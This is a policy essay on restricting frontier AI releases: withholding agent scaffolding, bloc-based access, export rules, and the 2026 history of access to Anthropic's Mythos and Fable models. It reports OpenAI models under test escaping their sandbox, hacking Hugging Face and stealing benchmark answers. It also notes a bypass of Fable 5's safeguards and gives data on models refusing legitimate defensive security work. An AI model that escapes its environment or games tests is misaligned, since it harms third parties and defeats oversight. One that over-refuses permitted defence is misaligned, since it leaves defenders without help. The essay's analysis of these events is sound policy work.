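A developer could instead withhold the agent training itself. It would publish the weights from before the model had practised with tools, and offer the later version only through hosted access. No scaffolding would fully make up the difference, because the published model would be worse at deciding what to do next.

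This restriction would last until someone else supplied the training, which is harder than writing an agent loop. Even OpenAI's own extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. But people already share recordings of agents at work for training open models, and *DCAS* (Thangarajah, 2026) found that a small set of recordings that included planning improved a model's performance with scaffolding it had not trained on. Rivals could also collect recordings from the stronger version if the developer sold hosted access to it.

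DCAS also suggests a way to combine the two restrictions. Most of the shared recordings come from one program, OpenHands, and models trained on them do much worse with other scaffolding, by up to 29 points according to Liu and Han. A developer could deliberately train a model to depend on private scaffolding in the same way, then publish only the weights. The planning result suggests that further training could undo much of this dependence. Until someone did that training, the model would be unreliable for anyone without the scaffolding, including people who wanted it for harmless work.

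Publishing the less trained model has similar drawbacks. It would be worse at hacking, but also at fixing bugs and organising files, so customers who wanted an agent would probably download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 instead. The developer would do better to leave out only the training in hacking, if that didn't make the model worse at ordinary programming.

### Computing power and expert staff

An agent also needs computing power and, for difficult work, people who can choose targets and judge its results. Webster notes that Anthropic's discoveries with Mythos came from skilled security experts using a new model and very large computing resources. A criminal group with similar weights and good scaffolding would still lack the experts and the computing power. Scaffolding is the easiest of the four to replace because anyone can copy it for free.

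Scaffolding does affect how much computing power a model needs to solve a task. Vats and Golev found that Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus used about 28,000 tokens per solved task with the program Goose and 1.15 million with OpenCode, at almost the same success rate. Withholding an unusually efficient program could therefore make an attack more expensive, even if the attack were no less likely to succeed.

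But Goose is open-source, and a developer's own product is not always cheap. Liu and Han calculated that, with the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. The programs' ranking also changes from model to model, so an attacker with a limited budget would have to try several, which is a small obstacle.

### Who has adopted it

No developer or government appears to have adopted this restriction as a safety policy. The closest proposal, in the forum post *Staged release*, is for hosted models. It tentatively suggests that developers first launch leading models without fine-tuning or "powerful scaffolding" and use the time to find problems. One reply objects that users normally add their own scaffolding and that it would be hard to define which kinds were too powerful. Another says that rate limits, monitoring and terms of service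 could prevent some kinds of scaffolding. A provider can use those measures only while it hosts the model, so they do not help once the weights are public.

On 9 January 2026, Anthropic began blocking other companies' tools, such as OpenCode, from using Claude subscriptions. It could do this because every request to its hosted models reached its servers. Customers could still use Claude in these tools by paying for the API, as Liu and Han did when they ran Opus 5.5 in OpenCode. The block also drew attention to OpenCode, which gained 18,000 GitHub stars in the next two weeks, according to AI Central.

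China's draft export rules are the closest legal match to this approach, because they list agents separately from models. According to Colville, they would ban the export of frontier agents for highly sensitive uses and require a licence for other frontier agents. Officials could therefore allow a company to publish a model's weights, for example, but delay its system for coordinating agents.

The draft does not require companies to separate weights from agent software, however. Colville expects the automatic licence for open release to cover technology in the restricted category, which includes frontier agents. A Chinese company could then publish both together, unless the agent fell under the ban. Even if officials withheld the agent software, foreign users could run the weights with OpenCode or another publicly available program.

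### The cost to legitimate users

Free alternatives reduce both the safety benefit of withholding agent software and the harm to legitimate users, but some harm remains. A developer usually knows which scaffolding suits its model, while users without that knowledge have to find out by trial and error. Inkling solved 32 of the 51 hard tasks with OpenCode but only 21 with Pi. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two programs in Liu and Han's tests, apparently because it did not continue answers that had reached a length limit. A large company can test several programs and fix such problems, but a school or small charity may conclude that the model is poor.

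Developers who withhold scaffolding can also end up withholding safety features. Permission checks and a good sandbox stop an agent from deleting the wrong files or sending private data to a stranger. Careful users want these protections and attackers may prefer to work without them, so developers should publish the sandbox and permission checks even if they hold back a powerful system for coordinating agents.

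A developer might also use the policy to justify a dangerous release. It might test the weights with simple scaffolding, get a low score for dangerous capability and publish them on the assumption that outsiders will do no better. Outsiders could disprove that within days, and the developer could not recall the weights. A safer test would use the strongest scaffolding available, including the developer's private software. If the model is too dangerous with that software, the developer should delay or withhold the weights, not just the software.

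The policy makes most sense when a model is safe enough to publish even with the developer's best scaffolding, but that scaffolding would make other open models much more dangerous. A new method of coordinating agents might have this effect. The developer could then publish the weights, withhold the method while defenders prepared, and lose little if someone else rebuilt it. The developer would first have to compare the method with good free scaffolding, repeating each run because a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

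## Preferential access for members of a political bloc

Bloc access depends on whether a user's country belongs to a favoured group of states, such as the United States and its allies, whereas an embargo or a withheld agent program treats all outsiders alike. Members might get a model earlier, with fewer safeguards or on their own servers, while other countries wait or use something weaker. The aim is to give defenders in friendly countries a lead over hostile governments and criminals. This works only if the provider can tell members from outsiders and members do not pass on what they receive.

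### What a bloc can offer its members

| What members get | What outsiders get | Whether the provider can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | An older model, or nothing | Yes, at once |
| Earlier hosted access | The same model some months later | Yes, though members keep what they have learned |
| Hosted access with fewer safeguards | The same model with stricter filters | Yes, at once |
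| Weights on a member's own secure server | Hosted access at most | Only if the server's design allows it |
| A copy of the weights | Hosted access at most | No |

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched in June 2026, show how a provider can vary the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has filters that block many requests about hacking, including some harmless ones, so Anthropic could offer it to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected defenders received it. A provider that sorted users by country could give Mythos 5 to a power company in Canada and Fable 5 to one in Kenya.

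Members can rely more on their access to a model when the developer has less control over it. If the developer operates a secure server in a member's country, the member's data stays in the country, but the developer can still switch the model off. If the member operates the server, with the weights encrypted so that staff can use the model but not copy the file, the model can keep running even if relations with the developer's government break down. An ordinary copy of the weights gives a member complete control of the model.

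### Checking who belongs

A provider can check a user's location, nationality or ownership. Location is the easiest to check, using an internet or billing address, but a reseller in a member country can get around this check. Checking nationality requires identity documents, which most online services do not ask for. Checking ownership means finding out where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters.

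The three tests can give different results for the same user. Suppose the bloc includes the United States, Germany and Ireland, but not China, India or Kenya.

| User | By location | By ownership | By nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish subsidiary of a Chinese company, with Irish staff | Member | Outsider | Member |
| German company's data centre in Kenya, with Kenyan staff | Outsider | Member | Outsider |
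| Indian engineer at an American bank in Ohio | Member | Member | Outsider |

If access depended only on location, the Chinese company could get the model through its Irish subsidiary. Chinese companies have reportedly used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips. A test based only on nationality would exclude the engineer in Ohio, whose employer may need the model to protect American customers. A test based on ownership gives the most sensible results, but it relies on each company to control its own staff, and owners can hide behind shell companies.

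Members usually have to accept conditions in return for access. A government might have to prevent smuggling, and a company might have to promise not to pass the model on. Each organisation that joined Anthropic's programme for Mythos in June 2026 first had to meet the company's security requirements. The most detailed conditions are in an American rule that never took effect in practice.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

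In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced chips and model weights. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It would have required a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Steptoe, these would have been the first export controls on model weights.

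| Group | Countries | Closed weights above the threshold | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The United States and 18 others | No licence for companies with headquarters there, if they met security conditions | Mostly no licence, after a written promise about their use |
| Middle | Most of the world | Officials would normally refuse | A limited amount for each country, and more for approved data centres |
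| Countries of concern | Macau and countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia | Officials would normally refuse | The existing strict controls |

The 18 others were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bureau chose places whose governments had acted to keep advanced technology from hostile users, and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the list. A Polish company would normally have been refused closed weights that a French company could have received without a licence, even though Poland belongs to both the EU and NATO.

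The bureau checked ownership as well as location. A company from a favoured country could have kept the weights in any country outside the last group. The German data centre in Kenya would therefore have qualified, but the Chinese company's Irish subsidiary would not have. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but the rule exempted employees of companies from favoured countries. The Indian engineer in Ohio could therefore have worked with the weights.

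Companies that received weights would have had to protect them with specific security measures. Chip buyers in the favoured group would have had to certify that they would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model above the threshold. For data centres that wanted approved status, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* mentions checks on staff, ownership and suppliers, and FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security.

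The rule did not restrict hosted access. A hospital in the middle group could have used the most advanced American models through an app or API, even though it could not have received the weights. This was a sensible distinction, because the bureau mainly worried that one stolen copy of the weights could spread worldwide at once.

The bureau exempted published weights because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now. It also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one, since nobody would need to steal them. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. If someone had published a model as good as a typical one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with less computation would no longer have needed a licence. A Chinese company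 could therefore have loosened American export controls by publishing a strong model.

Countries in the middle group could have earned better treatment, but mainly for chips. A government that promised to protect the chips could have had its country's allowance doubled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) includes a list for such countries, but it names none. Joining that list would not by itself have put a country in the favoured group for weights.

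Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". No company ever had to follow the controls on weights, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

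### Who received Mythos in 2026

A year later, access to Anthropic's Mythos models came to depend on the user's country, though with less planning. Anthropic chose the first users, and the US government then took over part of the selection.

| Date | Who had access | Who chose |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, mostly American, for Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Anthropic, after working with the US government and others |
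| 9 June | The public for Fable 5, and a few existing partners for Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Nobody, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The government barred foreigners, and Anthropic then shut out everyone |
| 26 June | More than 100 American organisations, for Mythos 5 | The government approved the list |
| 1 July | The public again, for Fable 5 | Anthropic, once the government had lifted its order |
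| By 10 September | The EU's cybersecurity agency, for Mythos 5 | Anthropic, after months of talks with the EU |

The programme began by giving defenders access to the model before others. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They used the model through hosted access and never received its weights. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and asked them to share what they learned where they could. Britain's AISI was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the model.

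By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added power, water, healthcare and communications organisations to the project, along with suppliers of widely used software. It looked for organisations where a breach of their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

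Anthropic was choosing organisations, but the result looked much like a bloc. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful 'Mythos' AI*, citing the Financial Times, lists 14 countries in the expansion. All but India and Switzerland had been in the favoured group of the 2025 rule. The overlap may reflect where important software companies are, as well as politics. The reported participants included Samsung, the payment network Swift and NATO.

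At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring every foreign national from both models. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that this included foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that it included the company's own foreign employees. The order applied equally to a British researcher and a Russian intelligence officer, which in effect reduced the bloc to the United States.

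The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it shut off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order allowed to use them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they needed their own nationality checks. A provider would have to build such checks in advance to obey a similar order without closing its service.

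The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were right, the order protected very little. Nationality was also a poor test of who would misuse the model, because an American criminal could have used the same method.

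The order also shut out people at AISI, who had helped make Fable 5 safer by taking part in safeguard testing before launch. But the government was acting on a broader concern. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that officials worried about military intelligence users in China and Russia. That worry applies more to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, than to Fable 5.

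*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Many were already in Project Glasswing. Foreign employees of the approved organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. The government was now trusting selected employers, much as the 2025 rule would have done, instead of checking each person's nationality.

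Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Its letter said that exports and deemed exports of both models no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious weaknesses in safeguards, and computing power for testing.

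Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 did not. Although lifting the export controls had removed the legal barrier, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about access for its other American and foreign partners.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, appeared on the Financial Times list in June but received Mythos 5 only after more than three months of negotiations over the type and scope of its access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The June order had made those talks harder. By September, a newer version, Mythos 5.1, existed, but neither ENISA nor AISI received it. It is unclear whether Anthropic or the US government made that decision.

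In October Anthropic opened a wider programme to security professionals who qualify. It includes Mythos 5.1 among its models and has three levels of access, and professionals apply for the level that suits their work. This is closer to selecting users by purpose than by country.

### How quickly shared weights would leak

All these decisions concerned hosted access, so Anthropic could reverse them. If a developer gave members the weights instead, each new holder would be another target for theft.

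Suppose each holder has a 2 per cent chance of a leak in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all n holders keep the weights safe that year is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The 2 per cent is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rate.

| Holders | Chance of a leak within six months | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
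| 5 | 5% | 10% |
| 20 | 18% | 33% |
| 50 | 40% | 64% |

The six-month column matters because shared weights only have to stay secret until an equally capable open model appears. If that takes about six months, a bloc of five has a good chance of preventing a leak in that time. If the restricted model is far ahead of its open rivals, the bloc has to protect it for longer. With twenty holders, the chance of a leak over three years would be 70 per cent.

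A larger bloc also needs stricter security. To keep the yearly risk of a leak at 10 per cent with twenty holders, each would have to reduce its risk to about 0.5 per cent. One careless member can cancel much of the benefit of the others' security. If four holders each have a 2 per cent risk and a fifth has a 20 per cent risk, the chance of a leak within a year is 26 per cent, about the same as for 15 holders with a 2 per cent risk each. A bloc should therefore give members the weights according to their security, even if it grants hosted access for political reasons.

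The table assumes that leaks are independent, which is doubtful, and this could make its estimates too high or too low. If all the holders use the same server design, one flaw could expose every copy at once. Leaks would then be more likely to happen together, so the chance of at least one would be lower than the table suggests for the same individual risk. But a spy agency that wants a single copy can look for the weakest holder, and more holders give it more choice. That could raise the risk at the weakest holder well above 2 per cent.

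Sharing by hosted access avoids extra copies, although members can still resell their accounts or use the model's answers for distillation.

### Shared defence

The main argument for sharing a model within a bloc is that allies depend on the same software. A successful attack on Swift, which is based in Belgium, could disrupt payments between American banks. A programme limited to American companies would leave such systems exposed, so sharing the model with allies also protects the United States.

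This is a strong reason to include foreign organisations, but a weaker reason to choose them by alliance. Programmers outside the bloc may maintain software that every member uses. They would qualify under Anthropic's criterion, the damage a successful attack could do, but not under a strict country list. Country still matters when a hostile government could force a company to hand over its access.

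Better access can also reward better security. A company that wants the model has a reason to vet its staff and protect its network, and a government has a reason to enforce its export laws. This works only if outsiders know what they must do to join. Organisations could work towards meeting Anthropic's security requirements, but those left off the American list of 26 June had little indication of how to get on it. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, told Reuters, "No one knows how these companies are picked."

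Limiting access to a bloc also spreads a model more slowly than open publication would. The Bureau of Industry and Security hoped the delay would give officials time to understand each generation of models before the weights reached more countries. But negotiations over access can take up much of the time before outsiders find a substitute. ENISA received Mythos 5 about five months after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview. Open models took about as long to catch up at hacking in AISI's mid-2026 tests, though they may take longer to match Mythos.

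### Dependence and exclusion

Members of a bloc have to rely on whoever controls the model. In June 2026, allied users lost Fable 5 overnight, though they had done nothing wrong. Researchers at Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held a workshop five days later. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, reports that the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington had a "kill switch" for American models, with less concern about the dangerous abilities that had prompted the order.

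A country that expects to lose access has good reason to find an alternative. The Stanford memo predicts that many governments will combine foreign models with domestic ones, including modified open-source models. These may be good enough for ordinary tasks such as translation or answering citizens' questions. Many national projects already build on Chinese weights, so an unreliable American bloc could strengthen China, the rival it was meant to hold back. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned in comments to Reuters that the longer American companies lack a way to release new models widely, the more likely China is to catch up.

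Exclusion can also leave defenders outside the bloc unprotected. A bank in Kenya may have to wait until someone publishes a comparable open model, while a hostile state can try to steal the restricted one. In Commey's terms, the attacker then finds a substitute faster than the defender. Members may also be harmed, because an attacker who breaks into the Kenyan bank may be able to reach its partners in London or New York.

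Some exclusion is unavoidable, because a bloc that admitted everyone would offer no protection. But each exclusion should rest on a reason that the excluded country or company can examine and challenge. Leaving out a military research institute in a hostile state is easy to justify, but it is much harder to explain why AISI could help test Fable 5's safeguards in May and yet could not use the model in late June.

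### Proposals for allies and middle powers

The Stanford memo discusses a bargain, which it calls assured access, that would make bloc access more reliable. The United States would promise certain countries lasting access to its most advanced models in return for safety and security commitments. This would suit a country that can manage with open models for most purposes but needs a better one for a few difficult tasks, such as defending a power grid.

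The memo also gives reasons to doubt that the bargain would work. Many countries do not trust American promises, and countries with something to trade, such as Brazil with its energy or India with its data, would get better terms than those without. Governments that worry most about jobs and development may see little value in commitments about catastrophic risks.

A contract with an American company would not solve the problem of trust. In June, the Commerce Department's order would have prevented Anthropic from keeping a promise of uninterrupted service to a foreign customer. A treaty between governments would be more reliable, though a later administration might withdraw from it. The strongest assurance would be a server in the member's own country that Washington could not switch off, but this would bring back the risk of leaks.

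Sharing the servers would reduce that risk. If twenty countries shared three secure sites, the yearly chance of a leak would be about 6 per cent under the same illustrative assumption, instead of 33 per cent with a copy in each country. The members would have to agree on who could use the sites and for what. The arrangement would also spread the power to cut off access among the three host governments, but would not remove it.

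Middle powers could instead build what the Stanford memo calls a "third stack", an alternative to the American and Chinese systems that would use open models and a variety of hardware. Its members would agree on common standards and pool their purchasing power. But each would be tempted to let the others pay, and the United States might offer some of them separate deals to keep the group from forming.

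Europe shows how difficult this would be. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* says the EU has 5 to 6 per cent of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 75 per cent for the United States. It estimates that models from Mistral, Europe's leading developer, lag 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese ones. The think tank wants governments to direct some of the EU's roughly €2 trillion in yearly public purchasing to European open-weight developers, except where closed models are much better. Like Özcan and colleagues, it would also give verified researchers restricted access to models too dangerous to publish. A group of countries could run such a scheme jointly.

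These plans are mostly about reliable access or shared development. None would have American companies give allied governments the weights of their best closed models. The 2025 rule came closest. It would have let companies from 18 other places hold such weights without a licence, but each developer could still have refused to share them.

China's nearest equivalent is the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose members it has promised easier terms for some technology exports. BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, appears to have no scheme for sharing restricted weights. China has had little need for one while its companies publish so many of their strongest models. If Beijing held back those releases, it could offer the weights to friendly governments first, and membership would become much more valuable.

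## The restrictions compared and combined

The four restrictions slow different groups of people, and a leak damages some of them more than others.

| Restriction | Whom it slows | Cost to defenders and other users | What one leak does | Whether anyone can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | Attackers with no substitute, until the weights come out | People who must run the model themselves have to wait | If someone posts the weights, the delay ends for everyone | The developer can change the date, but can't undo publication |
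| Release licence | The same attackers, for as long as the authority refuses | Some harmless models stay unpublished, and small developers struggle to pay for tests | If someone posts the weights, a refusal no longer matters | The authority can reverse a refusal, but not an approval once people have the weights |
| Weights without scaffolding | People who can't set up a free agent program, so almost nobody | Small organisations may get a worse agent with fewer safety features | The restriction ends, because the weights are already public | The developer can release the software later, but can't take back the weights |
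| Bloc access | Attackers and defenders outside the bloc | Outsiders go without, and members depend on the provider's government | The provider can close a leaked account, but can't recall leaked weights | Yes for hosted access, no for copies of the weights |

Combining a delay with a licence gives no extra protection against theft, because both depend on the same weights file staying secret. A leaked account does less harm than stolen weights. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026 a group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had opened only to selected defenders. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model from leaked details of the company's past practices. The group had not used the model for attacks, but it still had access when the story came out. Anthropic could shut the group out once it had traced the access, because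 the group had access to a hosted service, not the weights.

Every restriction in the table is easier to relax than to tighten. A developer that combines several should therefore start with the strictest.

### Commey's comparison of four release policies

Commey used a computer model to compare four policies: permanent controlled access, a defender-first window, immediate release of the weights with default safeguards (such as training to refuse harmful requests), and immediate release with minimal restrictions.

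The model scores each policy by adding up its yearly benefits minus its yearly harm, discounted at a rate of 0.35, then subtracting a one-time loss because nobody can recall published weights. With Commey's baseline values, the two immediate releases score as follows.

| | With safeguards | Minimal restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefits | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Yearly harm from sophisticated adversaries, allowing for defence | 0.36 | 0.28 |
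| Yearly harm from opportunists | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Yearly balance | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| Balance over time (divided by 0.35) | −0.73 | −1.44 |
| One-time loss | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Score | −1.11 | −1.96 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the differences between scores matter. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards. The safeguards make these adversaries slightly more harmful, because they reduce the value of defenders' work by 13 per cent. But they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, which affects the total much more. The defender-first window scores −1.07, slightly better than either release, and controlled access scores −1.46.

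Because the baseline values are only illustrative, Commey repeated the comparison at 2,048 settings spread evenly over ranges for thirteen inputs. The inputs include how fast each group finds a substitute, how much opportunists would misuse the model, how quickly selected defenders install protection, and how much openness benefits everyone else. Safeguarded open weights were best at 43.6 per cent of the settings, the defender-first window at 31.3 per cent, controlled access at 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights at 6.8 per cent.

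In Commey's comparison, how often controlled access was best depended more on how many people would misuse a model only if it were easy to get than on how quickly adversaries find substitutes. Controlled access was best at 2.5 per cent of the settings in the lowest quarter of the range for this opportunistic misuse, and at 38.2 per cent in the highest quarter. It was best at 25.3 per cent of the settings where adversaries were slowest to find substitutes, and at 12.9 per cent where they were fastest. Policy debates, however, concentrate on whether China already has a comparable model.

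A share of 18.3 per cent means that controlled access won at about 375 of the 2,048 settings. It is not a probability, because Commey did not choose the settings according to how likely they are. The shares also depend heavily on the ranges chosen, so an analyst could raise the share for controlled access fourfold without any new evidence. With narrower ranges, controlled access won 7.7 per cent of the settings, and with wider ones it won 32.3 per cent, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 per cent. Minimally restricted weights went from 0.5 to 10.6 per cent.

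The comparison also favours the defender-first window, because the model uses the best window length, up to two years, at every setting, while a real developer would have to guess. Even with this help, 118 of the window's 642 wins were by less than 0.01, so they were effectively ties.

Of the four restrictions in the first table, only delayed publication has a direct counterpart in Commey's model. The model leaves out withheld scaffolding. It has an imaginary planner who ranks the policies, but no licensing authority that might take months or make mistakes. It also leaves out bloc access, because it treats defenders outside the selected group as one population and can't compare a bank in Germany with one in Kenya. It combines sudden withdrawal, political interference and other risks of depending on a provider into general cost figures, although these risks were the main problems for foreign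 users of Fable 5 in June 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

Commey's figure of 13 per cent for how much safeguards hinder defenders is an assumption. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some idea of how much they can hinder defenders in practice.

The attackers were OpenAI's own models, which the company was testing for hacking ability, with reduced refusals, on a benchmark called ExploitGym (OpenAI, 2026). The models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to get from the test environment to the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's answers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. From there the attacker collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

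When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the records of the attack, hosted models blocked its requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the credentials it mentioned, inside the company.

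Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a self-hosted model tested and ready before an attack, but it does not want hosted providers to drop their safeguards. Providers can solve part of the problem by placing fewer restrictions on known defenders. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users, but only after the attack. A provider running such a programme has to guess in advance who will need help, and members still have to send their evidence to another company. Commey suggests an emergency mode for identified responders, or a vetted model that they can keep on their own machines without the developer having to publish it.

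One incident is not enough to establish how common such refusals are. Nobody repeated the analysis with an unrestricted hosted model, so GLM-5.2's contribution is also unclear. Hugging Face has more hardware and AI expertise than most victims, and its business depends on open models. The case is also not evidence that open release would prevent attacks, because the attacking models were running inside OpenAI.

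The incident is also weaker evidence against a short embargo than it first appears. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job even though it was about four months behind the best closed models at hacking. Hugging Face would have lost little if a developer had been delaying the weights of a stronger model that month, but far more if a government had stopped anyone publishing models as capable as GLM-5.2.

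*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides some broader evidence on refusals. It studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which American college students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused, deflected or gave only generic answers in 12.2 per cent of cases. The rate was 34.3 per cent for requests to analyse malware and 43.8 per cent for requests to make systems harder to attack. Students who said they had permission were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8 against 11.6 per cent), perhaps because attackers often make the same claim.

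The models in that study never refused to analyse logs, the task that went wrong at Hugging Face, perhaps because Hugging Face's logs were full of working attack code. Newer models may refuse more or less often than the 2024 models, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to current refusal rates. Still, they make it unlikely that Hugging Face's experience was an isolated case.

### Private and public incentives

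A developer deciding whether to publish weights considers its profit and the share of the harm it will have to pay for. Commey writes this as profit minus χ times the total harm, where χ is that share. If χ is small, a developer can be too open or too closed. The figures below are invented, with χ set at 5 per cent.

| Effect of publishing the weights | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit | +$50 million | −$50 million |
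| Benefits to everyone else | +$100 million | +$300 million |
| Total harm | −$400 million | −$100 million |
| Result for society | −$250 million | +$150 million |
| Result for the developer | +$30 million | −$55 million |

Developer A publishes a model that society would be better off without. It might earn little from selling access to models and want to undercut a rival that earns more, or to make its own model the industry standard. Most of the harm falls on strangers. Developer B sells subscriptions and keeps its weights private, although publishing them would do more good than harm. It may believe that it is acting for safety, but keeping the weights private also protects its revenue.

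Making developers pay for more of the harm would correct only one of these mistakes. If χ rose to 25 per cent, Developer A would lose $50 million by publishing, so it would keep its model closed. Developer B would have even less reason to publish and would need a reward for openness, such as the antitrust protection that the Manhattan Institute proposes.

Companies' positions on open weights often match their business models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, whoever made them, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from models that only they control. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter supporting open weights. The original signatories, listed in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also included Hugging Face, IBM, Mistral,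 Palantir and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator.

Google and OpenAI signed within days, and Amazon and SpaceX also joined. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. The Axios article *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to expand access to computing power. The letter doesn't commit signatories to publishing a model, which may be why companies that keep their best models closed could sign it so easily. James Landay of Stanford supports the letter's aim but thinks it doesn't go far enough. In *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (Stanford HAI, 2026), he argues that outsiders can't properly check or reproduce a model without its training data.

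Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models. In a statement published by Anthropic, he wrote that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also called for mandatory safety tests and disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave biology as a likely exception, because an attacker might soon be able to make a dangerous virus with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years to produce and distribute.

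Amodei's position also suits his company. He supports tighter limits on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, both of which would hold back Anthropic's competitors. But he is right about biology, and the signatories' best argument, that defenders can use open models to find and fix flaws, applies mainly to software. Tests of a model's specific abilities are a better guide to whether to release it than either side's general view of openness.

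### One model through every step

Suppose an American developer finishes training a large model on 1 January and wants to publish the weights. The developer is subject to a licensing law of a kind the United States does not yet have, and follows this schedule.

| Step | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold test | January | The developer and outside testers retrain the model as an attacker would and run it with the best available scaffolding |
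| Defender access | February to April | About 200 organisations use the hosted model to find and fix flaws |
| Public hosted access | May and June | Anyone can use the model with filters, and the developer watches for misuse |
| Licence decision | June | The authority reviews the evidence and decides |
| Release | 1 July | The developer publishes the weights |

In the January test, the model is far better at hacking than any open model, but no more useful for biological weapons than models already available. This result makes the rest of the schedule reasonable. If the model had been dangerous in biology, the developer should have kept it hosted with no release date.

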